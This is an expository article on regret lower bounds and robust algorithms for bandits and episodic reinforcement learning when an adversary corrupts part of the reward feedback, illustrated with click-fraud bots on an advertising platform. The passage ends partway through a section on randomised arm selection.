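# Lower bounds and impossibility results for learning under adversarial corruption

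## The learner, the adversary and the corruption budget

The theory of learning under adversarial corruption studies programs that learn by trial which actions earn rewards while an opponent falsifies part of the feedback. Online advertising is the standard example. A platform picks an advertisement for each page view, earns money when the visitor clicks, and gradually learns which advertisements draw clicks, while a competitor runs bots that pose as visitors. An upper bound shows that the platform's loss under a particular algorithm never exceeds a stated amount. A lower bound shows that, whatever algorithm the platform uses, it will lose at least a stated amount in some circumstances.

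The answers depend on details that are easy to overlook, such as whether the bots act before or after they see which advertisement the platform has chosen. Two theorems can look contradictory simply because they use different measures of interference or loss.

### Bandits and decision processes

The basic model is the multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from a gambler in front of several slot machines. The learner has K actions, or arms, and T rounds. Each arm a has a fixed distribution of rewards between 0 and 1, with a mean μ(a) that the learner does not know. In each round the learner picks one arm, collects a reward from its distribution, and learns nothing about what the other arms would have paid. Write μ* for the highest mean. The gap of arm a is Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a), and Δ alone stands for the gap of the second-best arm. If a_t is the arm picked in round t, the regret after T rounds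 is

R(T) = μ*·T − Σ_t μ(a_t),

the reward that the learner gave up by not playing the best arm throughout.

Suppose visitors click on advertisement A 30% of the time and on advertisement B 20% of the time, so Δ = 0.1. A platform that always shows B has a regret of 100,000 clicks over a million page views.

Without corruption, a good algorithm does much better. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) derives the regret rate from Successive Elimination, a method that tries the arms in turn and drops an arm once its confidence interval lies entirely below another arm's. The average of n rewards has an error of order √(log T/n), so the method needs about log T/Δ² tries to drop an arm with gap Δ. Each try adds Δ to the regret, so the arm's total regret is of order log T/Δ. For the two advertisements, this is about 138 clicks, ignoring constants.

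As the gap shrinks, log T/Δ grows without limit, although a learner who confuses two nearly equal arms loses little in each round. A second rate, of order √(KT), covers all gaps. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains intuitively why no algorithm can beat it. After T rounds, at least one arm has been tried at most T/K times. From that many tries, a learner can hardly distinguish a success rate of 1/2 from one of 1/2 + √(K/T). A learner who misses this difference loses √(K/T) in each of T rounds, or √(KT) in total. With two advertisements and a million views, √(KT) is about 1,414 clicks.

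Reinforcement learning adds states to the bandit problem. An episodic Markov decision process has S states, A actions and a horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. A bandit is the special case with one state and one step per episode. On the platform, the state might be the list of advertisements a visitor has already seen. At step h the learner sees the current state s, chooses an action a, receives a reward, and moves to a next state drawn from a distribution P_h(· | s, a). A policy π specifies an action for every state and step, and its value V^π is the expected total reward of one episode. Regret is the sum of V* − V^π over all episodes, where V* is the value of the best policy and π is the policy the learner used in that episode. The adversary can falsify the transitions as well as the rewards.

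### The corruption model

The model behind most of the bandit results comes from Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*. They wanted something between two older models. Algorithms for honest random rewards, Successive Elimination among them, base most of their decisions on a short early phase. An adversary who falsifies that phase, of length order log T, can make the algorithm discard the best arm for good. Algorithms for wholly adversarial rewards do not fall for this, but they cannot exploit the fact that most of the data are honest. In the intermediate model each round runs as follows:

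1. The learner settles on a probability for each arm.
2. Nature draws an honest reward r_t(a) for every arm a.
3. The adversary looks at these rewards, at everything that happened in earlier rounds and at the learner's probabilities, and replaces the rewards with r̃_t(a).
4. The learner draws an arm and sees the falsified reward of that arm only.

The corruption in round t is the largest change the adversary makes to any arm's reward, max_a |r̃_t(a) − r_t(a)|. Its budget C limits the sum of these amounts over all rounds.

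Lykouris and colleagues describe a bot that repeatedly makes searches that bring up a certain advertisement but never clicks on it. This makes the advertisement's click rate look low, which helps its rival. In the model, each such visit turns a reward that might have been 1 into a 0 and uses at most one unit of the adversary's budget. When clicks are the rewards, C is therefore at most the number of page views that the bots tamper with.

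Papers differ slightly in how they treat C. Lykouris and colleagues require total corruption to stay within C in every possible run. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, treat the total as random, because an adaptive adversary chooses its corruptions based on what it sees, and they state their bounds in terms of the actual total. The difference matters when a lower-bound proof uses a randomized adversary. Its total corruption may be C on average but exceed C in some runs, so the proof needs an extra step before it covers a hard limit.

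### When the adversary moves, and which changes count

The adversary in this model is weak because it fixes its changes for all arms before it sees which one the learner pulls. A strong adversary chooses its change after seeing the pull. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), the adversary observes both the chosen arm and its reward, then decides what the learner will see. Only changes to the chosen arm count against the budget. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of adversary for linear bandits, where the mean reward is a linear function of known features of the action. Wang and colleagues use different names, calling the 2018 adversary "medium" and reserving "weak" for one that does not react to the learner at all.

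An adversary that waits to see the platform's choice can need a much smaller budget. Suppose the bots want A to look like an advertisement with a 10% click rate, which means suppressing two of every three clicks on A, an average change of 0.2 per view. B then appears better by 0.1, and a platform using a good algorithm for uncorrupted data shows A only about log T/Δ² ≈ 1,380 times in a million views. A strong adversary corrupts only those views, which uses about 276 units, and the platform loses nearly 100,000 clicks. If the platform picks at random and still shows A occasionally, at unpredictable times, a weak adversary must have a falsified reward for A ready in every round, which uses about 200,000 units. Wang and colleagues show more generally that a logarithmic or at least sublinear budget can be enough after the choice, while the same effect before the choice takes a budget proportional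 to T.

A weak adversary is at a disadvantage only if the learner randomises. If the platform follows a fixed rule, a weak adversary can compute the next choice, falsify the data for that advertisement only, and use no more of its corruption budget than a strong one would. A guarantee against weak adversaries therefore often depends on the algorithm being randomised, and the same guarantee can fail against strong ones.

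The order of moves and the way of counting look like two separate choices. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, show that they come to the same thing. Imagine that before each page view the operator of the bots writes down instructions: if A appears, suppress the click; if B appears, do nothing. An operator who waits to see the advertisement can do nothing that such a sheet could not prescribe. In symbols, a strong adversary's change in round t is some function ε(H, a_t) of the history H and the chosen action a_t. Define a plan ε′_t(a) = ε(H, a) for every action a. The plan exists before the learner chooses, and it produces exactly the same change once the choice falls. Conversely, a strong adversary can carry out any such plan. (If the adversary also sees the reward, the sheet needs a line for each pair of advertisement and reward; nothing else changes.)

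Corruption can be counted in two ways. The first adds up the size of the change to the chosen action in each round, Σ_t |ε′_t(a_t)|. The second adds up the largest change to any action in each round, whichever action is chosen, Σ_t max_a |ε′_t(a)|. The first count describes a strong adversary and the second a weak one, so Liu and colleagues use a single adversary who always moves first and state their results for both counts.

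Since the change to the chosen action never exceeds the largest change to any action, a strong adversary with budget C can do everything that a weak one with budget C can do. A lower bound against weak adversaries therefore also holds against strong ones, while an upper bound proved for strong adversaries carries over to weak ones. Anyone comparing a published guarantee with a published impossibility result should first check which adversary each one assumes, because an algorithm that faces only weak adversaries can beat a strong-adversary lower bound without contradicting it.

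Some papers on linear bandits instead measure corruption as T times the largest single change, and others as √(T·Σ_t ε_t(a_t)²). If the bots falsify one click in a million views, the corruption is 1 by the sum over chosen actions, 1,000 by the square-root measure, and 1,000,000 by the largest-change measure. The three are equal only when the changes to the chosen actions have the same size in every round and no other planned change is larger.

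### Which rewards the regret counts

Clean-reward regret uses the honest rewards, as in the formula for R(T) above, while corrupted-reward regret uses the falsified ones, both for the learner and for the best fixed arm. Bogunovic and colleagues note that the right choice depends on whether a bot's fake click benefits the platform. The click is income if the platform keeps the advertiser's money, but worth nothing if the platform has to refund it. Gupta and colleagues favor clean rewards for click fraud and fake reviews because the aim there is to serve the honest users well, and that seems right for most of the applications that motivate the theory.

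The two notions of regret differ by at most 2C. The adversary can change any fixed arm's total reward over all rounds by at most C, because it changes the arm's reward in each round by at most that round's corruption. The learner's total also changes by at most C, for the same reason. The difference between the two totals therefore changes by at most 2C for every arm, and so does the largest of these differences, which is the regret. The argument also holds for a strong adversary, provided the rewards of arms the learner did not choose count as unaltered.

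An upper bound that already contains a term of order C therefore holds for both notions of regret, with a different constant. A smaller bound may hold for one but not the other. The algorithm Exp3, designed for fully adversarial rewards, keeps corrupted-reward regret near √(KT) however large C is. No algorithm can do this for clean-reward regret, which grows in proportion to C in the worst case. Gupta and colleagues explain that on such instances Exp3 loses heavily on uncorrupted rounds but makes up for it on corrupted ones, where it does better than the fixed arm it is compared with. They also define a variant of regret that counts only uncorrupted rounds, and a loss of order C is unavoidable for it too.

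R(T) uses mean rewards, and the literature calls it pseudo-regret. Realised regret uses the rewards that actually occurred and compares the learner with the arm that turned out best in that run. Lykouris and colleagues, who measure regret with corrupted rewards, define pseudo-regret as the largest expected shortfall against any one arm. They regard it as the weaker notion because a gain in one run can offset a heavy loss in another. Expected realised regret is never smaller than pseudo-regret, because the comparison arm may change from run to run. A lower bound on pseudo-regret is therefore also a lower bound on expected realised regret.

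For clean rewards, Gupta and colleagues convert an upper bound on pseudo-regret into one on realised regret. Suppose that pseudo-regret stays below B with probability 1 − δ, that B is at least 1/Δ, and that Δ is at least √(log(K/δ)/T). Then, with only slightly lower probability, realised regret exceeds B by at most √(B·log(1/δ)/Δ). For the two advertisements, with B = 138 and δ = 1%, the excess is at most about 80 clicks. This difference rarely affects how theorems compare.

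### A total budget or a fraction of the data

A budget C is a fixed amount of corruption that the adversary can use at any time. With C = 1,000, the bots can control everything the platform sees in the first thousand views. But once the platform has shown each advertisement 500,000 times, the bots can have shifted either average by at most 0.002, a fiftieth of the gap.

If the adversary may corrupt a fraction ε of all samples, its budget grows with the data, up to εT over T rounds. With ε = 0.1, the bots can keep an average 0.1 away from the truth for as long as the platform collects data. Gupta and colleagues consider the case in which each round is independently open to corruption with a fixed probability η, and point out that to the learner this looks like a bandit whose mean rewards have shifted by up to η. Their regret bound is Õ(ηT + Σ_a 1/Δ(a)), where the sum runs over the suboptimal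 arms. The ηT term allows a constant loss per round, however large T is. When corruption is limited to a fraction of the data, the natural quantity to study is often the suboptimality floor, which is how far from the best policy the learner must remain even with unlimited data.

When the budget is a fraction of the rounds, the corrupted rounds may be random, or the adversary may choose them as long as it has never corrupted more than a fraction η of the rounds so far. This limit prevents the adversary from concentrating its corruption in the early rounds, which a total budget allows and which does the most damage to elimination algorithms.

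Settings also differ in whether the learner knows C. Many algorithms need C to widen their confidence intervals, but a platform seldom knows how many bots it faces. Not knowing C hurts performance only a little against a weak adversary but a great deal against a strong one. A lower bound for learners that know C also holds for those that don't.

The five papers on corruption combine these choices differently. All of them work mainly with a total budget.

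| Paper | Adversary | Regret counted on | Budget known to the learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | weak | corrupted rewards, realised and pseudo | both cases |
| Gupta and colleagues | weak | clean means, pseudo | mainly unknown |
| Bogunovic and colleagues | strong | clean means, pseudo | both cases |
| Wang and colleagues | strong | clean rewards, mainly realised | both cases |
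| Liu and colleagues | both, through the two counts | clean means, pseudo | mainly known |

### What a lower bound claims

The simplest lower bound is for the case without corruption. For every K, every T that is not too small, and every algorithm, there is an instance on which the expected regret is at least c·√(KT), where c is a fixed constant. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* states it with c = 1/24. For two arms and a million rounds, this means an expected loss of at least about 59 clicks on some instance. Writing the bound as Ω(√(KT)) omits the constant and so hides how small this number is. The lower bound under corruption has the same form, but an instance also includes a strategy for the adversary that stays within C.

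The theorem says that every algorithm has a bad instance, which may differ from one algorithm to another. No single instance defeats every algorithm. For example, a platform that always shows A, ignoring the data, has zero regret when A is the better advertisement, whatever the bots do, but it fails when B is better. Any proof must therefore consider at least two instances, one where A is better and one where B is better, and show that no algorithm does well on both.

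Equivalently, one can draw the instance at random from a fixed family, without tailoring it to the algorithm, and show that every algorithm has high regret on average over the draw. As *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* explains, high average regret implies that at least one member of the family is bad for the algorithm. Conversely, if every algorithm suffers regret R on some member of a family of two, its average regret over a fair coin toss between them is at least R/2. With corruption, each member of the family includes its own adversary strategy.

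These are worst-case bounds, so an algorithm may still do well on most problems, including the ones a given platform meets. In the corrupted setting, the worst case also assumes a powerful adversary. The adversary in Bogunovic and colleagues' model, for instance, knows the true reward parameters and sees the random noise in each round before it acts. Few click-bot operators have that much information. The bound therefore limits what anyone can guarantee in advance, but it is a poor predictor of how much harm a particular attack will do.

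Some lower bounds apply only to certain algorithms. The version of the logarithmic clean-case bound that applies to each instance separately must assume that the algorithm performs tolerably on every instance; otherwise the platform that always shows A would be a counterexample. Many corruption results have a similar condition. For example, the lower bound of Lykouris and colleagues covers algorithms whose pseudo-regret is of order log T/Δ when C = 0. The theorem does not cover algorithms with a somewhat worse clean-case rate, and its conclusion may not hold for them.

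## How a corruption lower bound is proved

Proofs of lower bounds cover every algorithm by reasoning about the data instead of the algorithm. If two situations require different actions but produce the same data, no algorithm can choose correctly in both. Without corruption, two such situations look alike only by chance, and the resemblance fades as data accumulate. An adversary can maintain the resemblance until the corruption budget runs out. Most of the work in proving a corruption lower bound is finding a way to make the situations look alike using little of the budget, and calculating how long the budget lasts.

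The proofs follow the same five steps:

1. Choose two environments with different best actions. For the two advertisements, let visitors click on A 30% of the time and on B 20% of the time in environment 1, and swap the rates in environment 2.
2. Specify what the adversary does in each environment, so that the learner's feedback has the same distribution in both, or nearly the same.
3. Add up the corruption and check that it stays within C, using the count (weak or strong) that the theorem assumes. This determines the number of rounds n that the disguise can last.
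4. Bound how well any learner can tell the environments apart after n rounds of disguised feedback.
5. Convert the confusion into regret.

The conversion in step 5 is short. Write P₁ and P₂ for probabilities in the two environments, and R₁ and R₂ for the learner's expected clean-reward regret. Showing B costs Δ in environment 1, and showing A costs Δ in environment 2, so

R₁ + R₂ ≥ Δ · Σ_{t≤n} [P₁(a_t = B) + P₂(a_t = A)].

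The bracket is the sum of the learner's two error probabilities in round t. If this sum is at least β in each of the n rounds, the larger of the two regrets is at least βΔn/2. Later rounds cannot reduce this regret, because clean-reward regret never decreases. Step 4 is to find β.

### How well a learner can tell two environments apart

Let P and Q be the distributions of the learner's transcript in environments 1 and 2. The transcript lists every action and all the feedback from the first n rounds. An event E is anything that one can check from the transcript, such as "the learner showed B in round 500". The total variation distance is the largest difference between the two probabilities of any one event:

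TV(P, Q) = max_E |P(E) − Q(E)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the transcript always reveals the environment. Write Eᶜ for the event that E does not happen. Then

P(E) + Q(Eᶜ) = 1 − [Q(E) − P(E)] ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q).

Let E be the event that the learner shows B in round t. Then the left side is the bracketed expression from step 5, so the learner loses at least Δn(1 − TV)/2 in one of the environments.

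Total variation is awkward to compute over thousands of rounds, so most proofs go through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up from round to round:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

Here x runs over the possible transcripts and log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is the average, when P is the true distribution, of the logarithm of how much likelier the transcript is under P than under Q. It is zero only if P and Q are the same, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value. Suppose that the feedback from action a has distribution P_a in environment 1 and Q_a in environment 2, and let N_a be the number of times the learner takes that action. Then

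KL(P‖Q) = Σ_a E_P[N_a] · KL(P_a‖Q_a),

where E_P is the average in environment 1. The learner's own choices add nothing, because the same algorithm runs in both environments. P_a and Q_a describe the feedback after corruption. If the adversary varies its changes with the history, one adds the divergences round by round, each given the past, and averages over the past.

Two inequalities lead back to total variation:

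- Pinsker's inequality: TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2).
- The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality: TV(P, Q) ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL(P‖Q))). It implies P(E) + Q(Eᶜ) ≥ ½·exp(−KL(P‖Q)), which is the form that bandit proofs usually quote.

*Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) states both Pinsker's inequality and the Bretagnolle–Huber bound for n independent samples, where the KL divergence is n times that of a single sample. Pinsker's inequality is tighter up to a divergence of about 1.594, as *On $f$-Divergences* (2018) notes. From 2 onwards it is useless, because it bounds the total variation distance by 1 or more, and that distance never exceeds 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound always stays below 1, so it implies that the learner has some probability of error at any divergence.

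*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives a short proof of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality by reducing it to the case of two coins. If E is the event for which |P(E) − Q(E)| is largest, recording only whether E happened turns the transcript into a coin toss with probability of heads p = P(E) in one environment and q = Q(E) in the other. Discarding the rest of the transcript cannot increase the divergence, so it is enough to prove the inequality for coins. For coins with divergence k, Jensen's inequality gives exp(−k) ≤ (√(pq) + √((1−p)(1−q)))², and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the right side by 1 − (p − q)².

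If the rate of honest clicks on A is 30% in one environment and 20% in the other, the divergence is about 0.028 per view. After 20 views of A it is 0.56, so Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation by 0.53 and Bretagnolle–Huber bounds it by 0.66. After 100 views Pinsker's bound is 1.19, which is useless because total variation never exceeds 1, while Bretagnolle–Huber still gives a lower bound of 0.03 on the sum of the two error probabilities. After 1,000 views that lower bound is less than one in a trillion. Without corruption, a learner can soon detect a gap of 0.1.

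A cruder argument works if the learner takes only a few informative samples. In the main lower-bound proof by Lykouris and colleagues, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ − Δ in one environment and ½ + Δ in the other. If Δ = 1/6, each outcome is at most twice as likely in one environment as in the other. With m samples of that arm, the probability of an event therefore differs between the two environments by a factor of at most 2^m.

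Often the adversary can make P_a and Q_a equal for every action. Every event then has the same probability in both environments, so TV and KL are both zero. The two error probabilities add up to exactly 1, and the proof doesn't need an inequality to bound their sum. The loss is at least Δn/2, provided that the adversary always has enough budget to corrupt all n rounds.

### Four disguises

The adversary's simplest disguise is to remove from the feedback, for a while, everything that depends on which action is best. Bogunovic and colleagues give a noiseless example in which one action has reward 1 and the other has reward −1, and the learner does not know which is which. The adversary reports zero for both until the budget runs out, which takes C rounds if C is a whole number. In each of these rounds, the learner's choice is wrong in one of the two possible environments and adds 2 to the regret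 there, so the regret is at least C in one of them. The argument holds for any learner, even one that knows C.

The adversary can also corrupt both environments toward a common midpoint, making the better action look worse and the worse action look better until their rewards are almost equal. Each action's reward then changes by about Δ/2. Since only the largest change in a round counts, the corruption in that round is about Δ/2 instead of Δ. In the example with rewards 1 and −1, the midpoint is 0.

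Zhao and Tan (2026) carry out all five steps with this disguise in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*. The simplest version of their example has two actions with mean losses Δ/2 and −Δ/2, and the learner does not know which is which. Every observed loss is +1 or −1. For n rounds the adversary shrinks the means to ±1/(8√n). Corruption here is the change in the mean loss, so each of these rounds adds exactly Δ/2 − 1/(8√n) to the total, which is the same in every run.

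The remaining gap of 1/(4√n) is too small for the learner to detect. Each round contributes a divergence of about 1/(32n), so n rounds contribute about 1/32, and Pinsker's inequality puts the total variation at no more than about 1/8. (Zhao and Tan use the chi-squared divergence instead and need only a distance below ½.) Choosing actions adaptively does not help the learner, because one can produce the whole transcript from n hidden random signs and the learner's own coin tosses, so the transcript contains no more information about the environment than the signs do.

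Zhao and Tan measure regret on the corrupted losses, where two equally good actions would cause no regret, so they leave a small gap between the actions. Their bound is √n/16, where n is the smaller of T and 2C/Δ (rounded down). For large T this is of order √(C/Δ).

A third disguise replays the feedback of a different, clean environment. Suppose A is best in environment 1, and the adversary changes nothing there. In environment 2, B is best, but whenever the learner chooses B, the adversary substitutes a reward that B would have given in environment 1. The learner then behaves as it would in environment 1, where a good algorithm soon almost stops choosing B. A strong adversary corrupts rewards only when the learner chooses B, so the total corruption is the change per choice times the number of such choices. The 276-unit attack on the advertising platform was a replay of this kind, with the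 roles of A and B exchanged.

An algorithm that does better on clean data tries the inferior action, B, fewer times, so the replay needs less corruption. But a proof by replay applies only to learners with a guarantee on clean data, because a learner that keeps trying B will exhaust the corruption budget. Bogunovic and colleagues use a replay to prove their theorem about learners that do not know C.

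The last way to disguise the environments is to concentrate the corruption budget on the action the learner samples least. With K actions, the learner takes at least one of them no more than n/K times in the first n rounds. The proof sets up K environments, each with a different action as the only good one, and the adversary makes the good action look ordinary each time the learner takes it. The environments look alike until the learner has taken the good action often enough to exhaust the budget, and the learner does not know which action to persist with. This can make the loss grow with K, but only against a strong adversary, because a weak one commits before seeing the learner's choice and so has to corrupt the good action's reward in every round. Lykouris and colleagues apply a similar idea over time by looking for a long stretch of rounds in which the learner hardly samples the worse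 arm.

### Hiding a gap of 0.1 with a budget of 1,000

The adversary can hide which of the two advertisements is better by deleting clicks. In each round, if the visitor would click on the better advertisement, the adversary deletes that click with probability 1/3. It leaves the other advertisement alone. Both advertisements then appear to have a click rate of 20%, so the feedback is identical in both environments.

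A deletion costs one unit and happens with probability 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1, so hiding the gap costs Δ per round on average. A budget of 1,000 pays for about 10,000 blind rounds. In each of them the learner's two error probabilities add up to 1, and an error costs 0.1 clicks. The two expected regrets therefore add up to 1,000 clicks, and at least one of them is 500 or more. In symbols, the adversary buys C/Δ blind rounds and the learner loses Δ/2 in each:

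(C/Δ) · (Δ/2) = C/2.

The loss does not depend on the gap Δ. With Δ = 0.01, the blind phase lasts 100,000 views, but each error loses a tenth as many clicks, so the total loss is again 500 clicks.

Lykouris and colleagues make the same argument in a remark, for Δ = 1. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. The adversary makes them look identical for the first C rounds, so the learner can only guess, and its regret on the clean rewards is C/2. They point out that this holds regardless of how well the algorithm performs on clean data.

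Their choice of Δ = 1 simplifies the argument, because C units are then enough to alter exactly C rounds. Using "the first C rounds" in a problem with Δ = 0.1 gives a lower bound of ΔC/2, or 50 clicks, which misses nine tenths of the damage. The proof of Lykouris and colleagues' main lower bound does count this way. It allows a full unit for each of C altered rounds and gets a loss of order ΔC, which they can write as Ω(C) because Δ is a fixed constant there.

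For Δ below 1, the calculation is not yet a proof because the number of deletions is random. Over 10,000 rounds, it has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 30, so the adversary exceeds a hard limit of 1,000 in about half of all runs.

The usual fix is to keep some of the budget in reserve and make the adversary stop when the budget runs out. Suppose the adversary plans to hide the gap for only 9,000 rounds. The expected number of deletions is then 900, with a standard deviation of about 28. By Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random variables, the probability p that the adversary would need more than 1,000 deletions is below 0.3%.

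Now compare each real environment with an imaginary one in which the adversary has no limit. The two imaginary environments produce identical feedback for all 9,000 rounds. A real environment differs from its imaginary version only in runs where the adversary has to stop early, so the probability of any event differs by at most p. The learner's two error probabilities therefore add up to at least 1 − 2p, and the larger regret is at least

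½ × 0.1 × 9,000 × (1 − 0.006) ≈ 447 clicks.

The hard limit lowers the proven bound by about a tenth here. The fraction lost is smaller for larger budgets, because a reserve of order √(C·log C) is enough.

If the reward is a mean plus random noise, the adversary can simply subtract Δ from the better action's reward, so the corruption in every round is exactly Δ. This does not work for clicks, because subtracting 0.1 from a click (1) or a non-click (0) gives 0.9 or −0.1, and either value would expose the tampering.

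The constant ½ can be improved by applying the common-middle disguise to clicks. In 24% of rounds (0.3 × 0.8), the visitor would click on the better advertisement but not on the other. If the adversary swaps these two outcomes in 5% of all rounds, both advertisements appear to have a click rate of 25%. A swap changes two rewards but uses only one unit of the budget, so hiding the gap now uses an average of 0.05 units per round. The budget lasts about 20,000 rounds, and the learner loses nearly 1,000 clicks, or C instead of C/2.

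### Where such proofs go wrong

A proof enforces the budget only on average if it bounds the expected total corruption but gives the adversary no rule for stopping. A reserve repairs the proof if the total stays close to its mean, as it does for the deleted clicks, but may not help otherwise. For example, an adversary that uses 100,000 units of corruption with probability 1% and none otherwise uses 1,000 on average, but a hard limit of 1,000 would prevent almost all of the corruption it planned.

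Another common error is to use a corrupted instance outside the allowed class. Lykouris and colleagues require the altered rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so an adversary cannot lower an arm's mean reward by 0.1 if it starts at 0.05. In a replay, the imitated environment must satisfy every assumption of the theorem, because the learner's clean-case guarantee holds only in such environments. Writing down both environments and the altered feedback with actual numbers, then checking them against the definitions, usually reveals the error.

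The same check can reveal an overlooked difference that the learner can see. There is one in Bogunovic and colleagues' proof for unknown budgets, where the mean reward is the inner product of an action's known features and an unknown parameter vector. Their two instances share the parameter (½, ½), but the second action has features (0, ¼) in one and (0, ¾) in the other. Because the learner knows the features, it could tell the instances apart before the first round. The theorem still holds, because one can fix the features at (½, 0) and (0, ½) and instead change the parameter from (½, ¼) to (½, ¾), which leaves every mean reward as it was.

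Measuring regret on the wrong rewards can change a result by a large factor. In Zhao and Tan's construction with Δ = 0.1, C = 1,000 and T = 20,000, every learner has a regret of at least about 870 on clean losses in one of the environments. On corrupted losses, even a learner who is wrong in every round has a regret of only about 35. A proof also can't switch between the two notions at the end, because they can differ by 2C, so a lower bound of C/2 on one implies nothing about the other. A reader can catch this error by checking how much regret the proof assigns to a wrong choice. This should be the original gap for clean-reward regret, and the gap that remains after the adversary's changes for corrupted-reward regret.

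Finally, a bound may hold only when T is larger than its statement requires. The C/2 argument needs C/Δ blind rounds. If T is smaller, the blind phase covers the whole game and the argument gives only ΔT/2. A claimed bound can be checked against a learner that tosses a coin in every round, which loses ΔT/2 in both environments whatever the adversary does. With Δ = 0.1 and T = 4,000, this loss is 200 clicks, so a claim that every learner loses 500 in one of these environments must be false.

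If the prover can choose the gap, setting Δ = 1 reduces the requirement T ≥ C/Δ to T ≥ C. If the gap is part of the problem, the theorem must either include T ≥ C/Δ as a condition or give the bound as ½·min(C, ΔT). Zhao and Tan explicitly require C ≥ 1/Δ and T ≥ 1/Δ², which for a gap of 0.1 means a budget of at least 10 and at least 100 rounds. These conditions guarantee n ≥ 1/Δ², so the shrunken mean 1/(8√n) is at most Δ/8 and the adversary does narrow the gap.

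## Regret proportional to the budget in multi-armed bandits

Even a learner who knows the corruption budget C must incur regret proportional to it. With K arms, this unavoidable regret, measured on the clean rewards, is of order C against a weak adversary, regardless of K, and of order KC against a strong one. It adds to the regret incurred without corruption, and existing algorithms achieve both totals up to constants and logarithmic factors.

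### One good arm among K

Suppose a platform has ten advertisements. Every visitor would click on the same one if shown it, and nobody would click on the other nine, but the platform does not know which one is good. An adversary with a corruption budget of C = 1,000 deletes clicks on the good advertisement.

A weak adversary uses one unit of its budget in every round, whichever advertisement the platform shows, so the budget lasts 1,000 rounds. The platform sees no clicks in those rounds and can only guess which advertisement is good. Averaged over the ten possible positions of the good advertisement, it guesses wrong nine times in ten and loses 900 clicks. With K arms and a budget of C, the loss is C(1 − 1/K), which for two arms is the C/2 derived earlier.

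A strong adversary corrupts feedback only when the good advertisement appears, so it can hide that advertisement for 1,000 showings instead of 1,000 rounds. The platform must therefore show an advertisement 1,001 times before it can rule it out, and it does not know which one is good. As long as no click appears, the advertisements reach 1,001 showings in some order. By the time the j-th one does, the platform has shown the others at least 1,001·(j − 1) times. If the j-th advertisement is the good one, each of those showings loses a click. Averaged over j from 1 to 10, the loss is at least 1,001 × 4.5, or about 4,500 clicks.

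The same argument works if the good arm pays ε instead of 1. The adversary can then hide m = ⌊C/ε⌋ pulls of it, and the average regret is at least

ε(m + 1)(K − 1)/2 > (K − 1)C/2,

provided that T is at least K(m + 1). Randomising does not help the learner here. Any sequence of coin tosses produces some order of arms, and the average over positions is at least this large for every order.

Wang and colleagues prove their Ω(KC) theorem with the same K instances but a coarser count of pulls. After (C/ε)·(K/2) rounds, at least half the arms have had at most C/ε pulls each. If the good arm is one of them, the regret is at least C(K/2 − 1), or 4,000 clicks in the example. For K = 2 this bound is zero, while averaging over the good arm's position still gives C/2.

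The theorem requires T > KC, which is enough when the good arm's reward is close to 1. A smaller gap ε requires about KC/ε rounds. If T is below KC, the adversary can use the same strategy with a budget of about T/K, and the learner loses roughly T/4 or more.

### Elimination with wider confidence intervals

The bound for strong adversaries is tight because a small change to Successive Elimination achieves it. The learner pulls every remaining arm once per pass. After n passes it gives each arm's average reward a confidence interval of radius

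√(log(2KT/δ)/n) + C/n,

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. It drops an arm when its average lies more than two radii below the highest one.

The first term covers random noise, and the second covers the adversary, who can move the average of n rewards by at most C/n even if all the corruption hits one arm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true means therefore stay inside their intervals and the learner never drops the best arm. This argument does not depend on when the adversary moves, so it holds against strong adversaries.

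If we ignore noise, the adversary can shrink the observed difference between the best arm and an inferior arm with gap Δ by at most C/n. The learner drops the inferior arm once this difference exceeds 2C/n, which must happen once n exceeds 3C/Δ. Each of those pulls loses Δ, so the corruption adds at most about 3C to the regret from this arm. The factor K arises because the adversary can protect all K − 1 inferior arms at once by corrupting only the best arm. In the example with ten advertisements, the total added regret is at most about 27,000 clicks, six times the lower bound.

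With noise, the proof by Wang and colleagues allows each inferior arm up to 64·log(2KT/δ)/Δ² + 8C/Δ pulls. Multiplying by Δ and adding up the arms gives regret of order

Σ_a log T/Δ(a) + KC.

Lykouris and colleagues had introduced this algorithm for weak adversaries with a weaker bound, whose corruption term was Σ_a C/Δ(a). Their proof allowed about C/Δ² pulls to account for corruption, but C/Δ pulls are enough, since the error from corruption falls as 1/n, faster than the 1/√n of random noise. Dividing by Δ makes the corruption term ten times larger when the gaps are 0.1. They remarked that this division was unnecessary, but didn't give the details.

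Wang and colleagues also give a version whose regret bound does not depend on the gaps. It stops eliminating arms after a set number of pulls and divides the remaining rounds evenly among the surviving arms. Its regret is of order √(KT log T) + KC, and the lower bound is Ω(√(KT) + KC). With K = 10 arms and T = 1,000,000 rounds, √(KT) is about 3,160, so the corruption term KC is larger than √(KT) once the budget C exceeds about 316.

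They also state a gap-dependent lower bound as a limit for T → ∞, but KC/log T goes to zero in that limit if C is fixed, so the gap-independent bound is more informative to cite.

The wide intervals increase the algorithm's regret even when no one attacks. A learner who prepares for C = 1,000 can suffer regret of order KC on uncorrupted data.

### What random choice does to the corruption

A weak adversary cannot choose which pulls to corrupt. Suppose the learner plans N rounds and picks arm a in each of them with probability q, so that it expects n = qN pulls of a. The adversary spreads C units of corruption over this arm's rewards. On average only qC of them land in rounds when the learner pulls the arm, and the average reward moves by

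qC/n = C/N.

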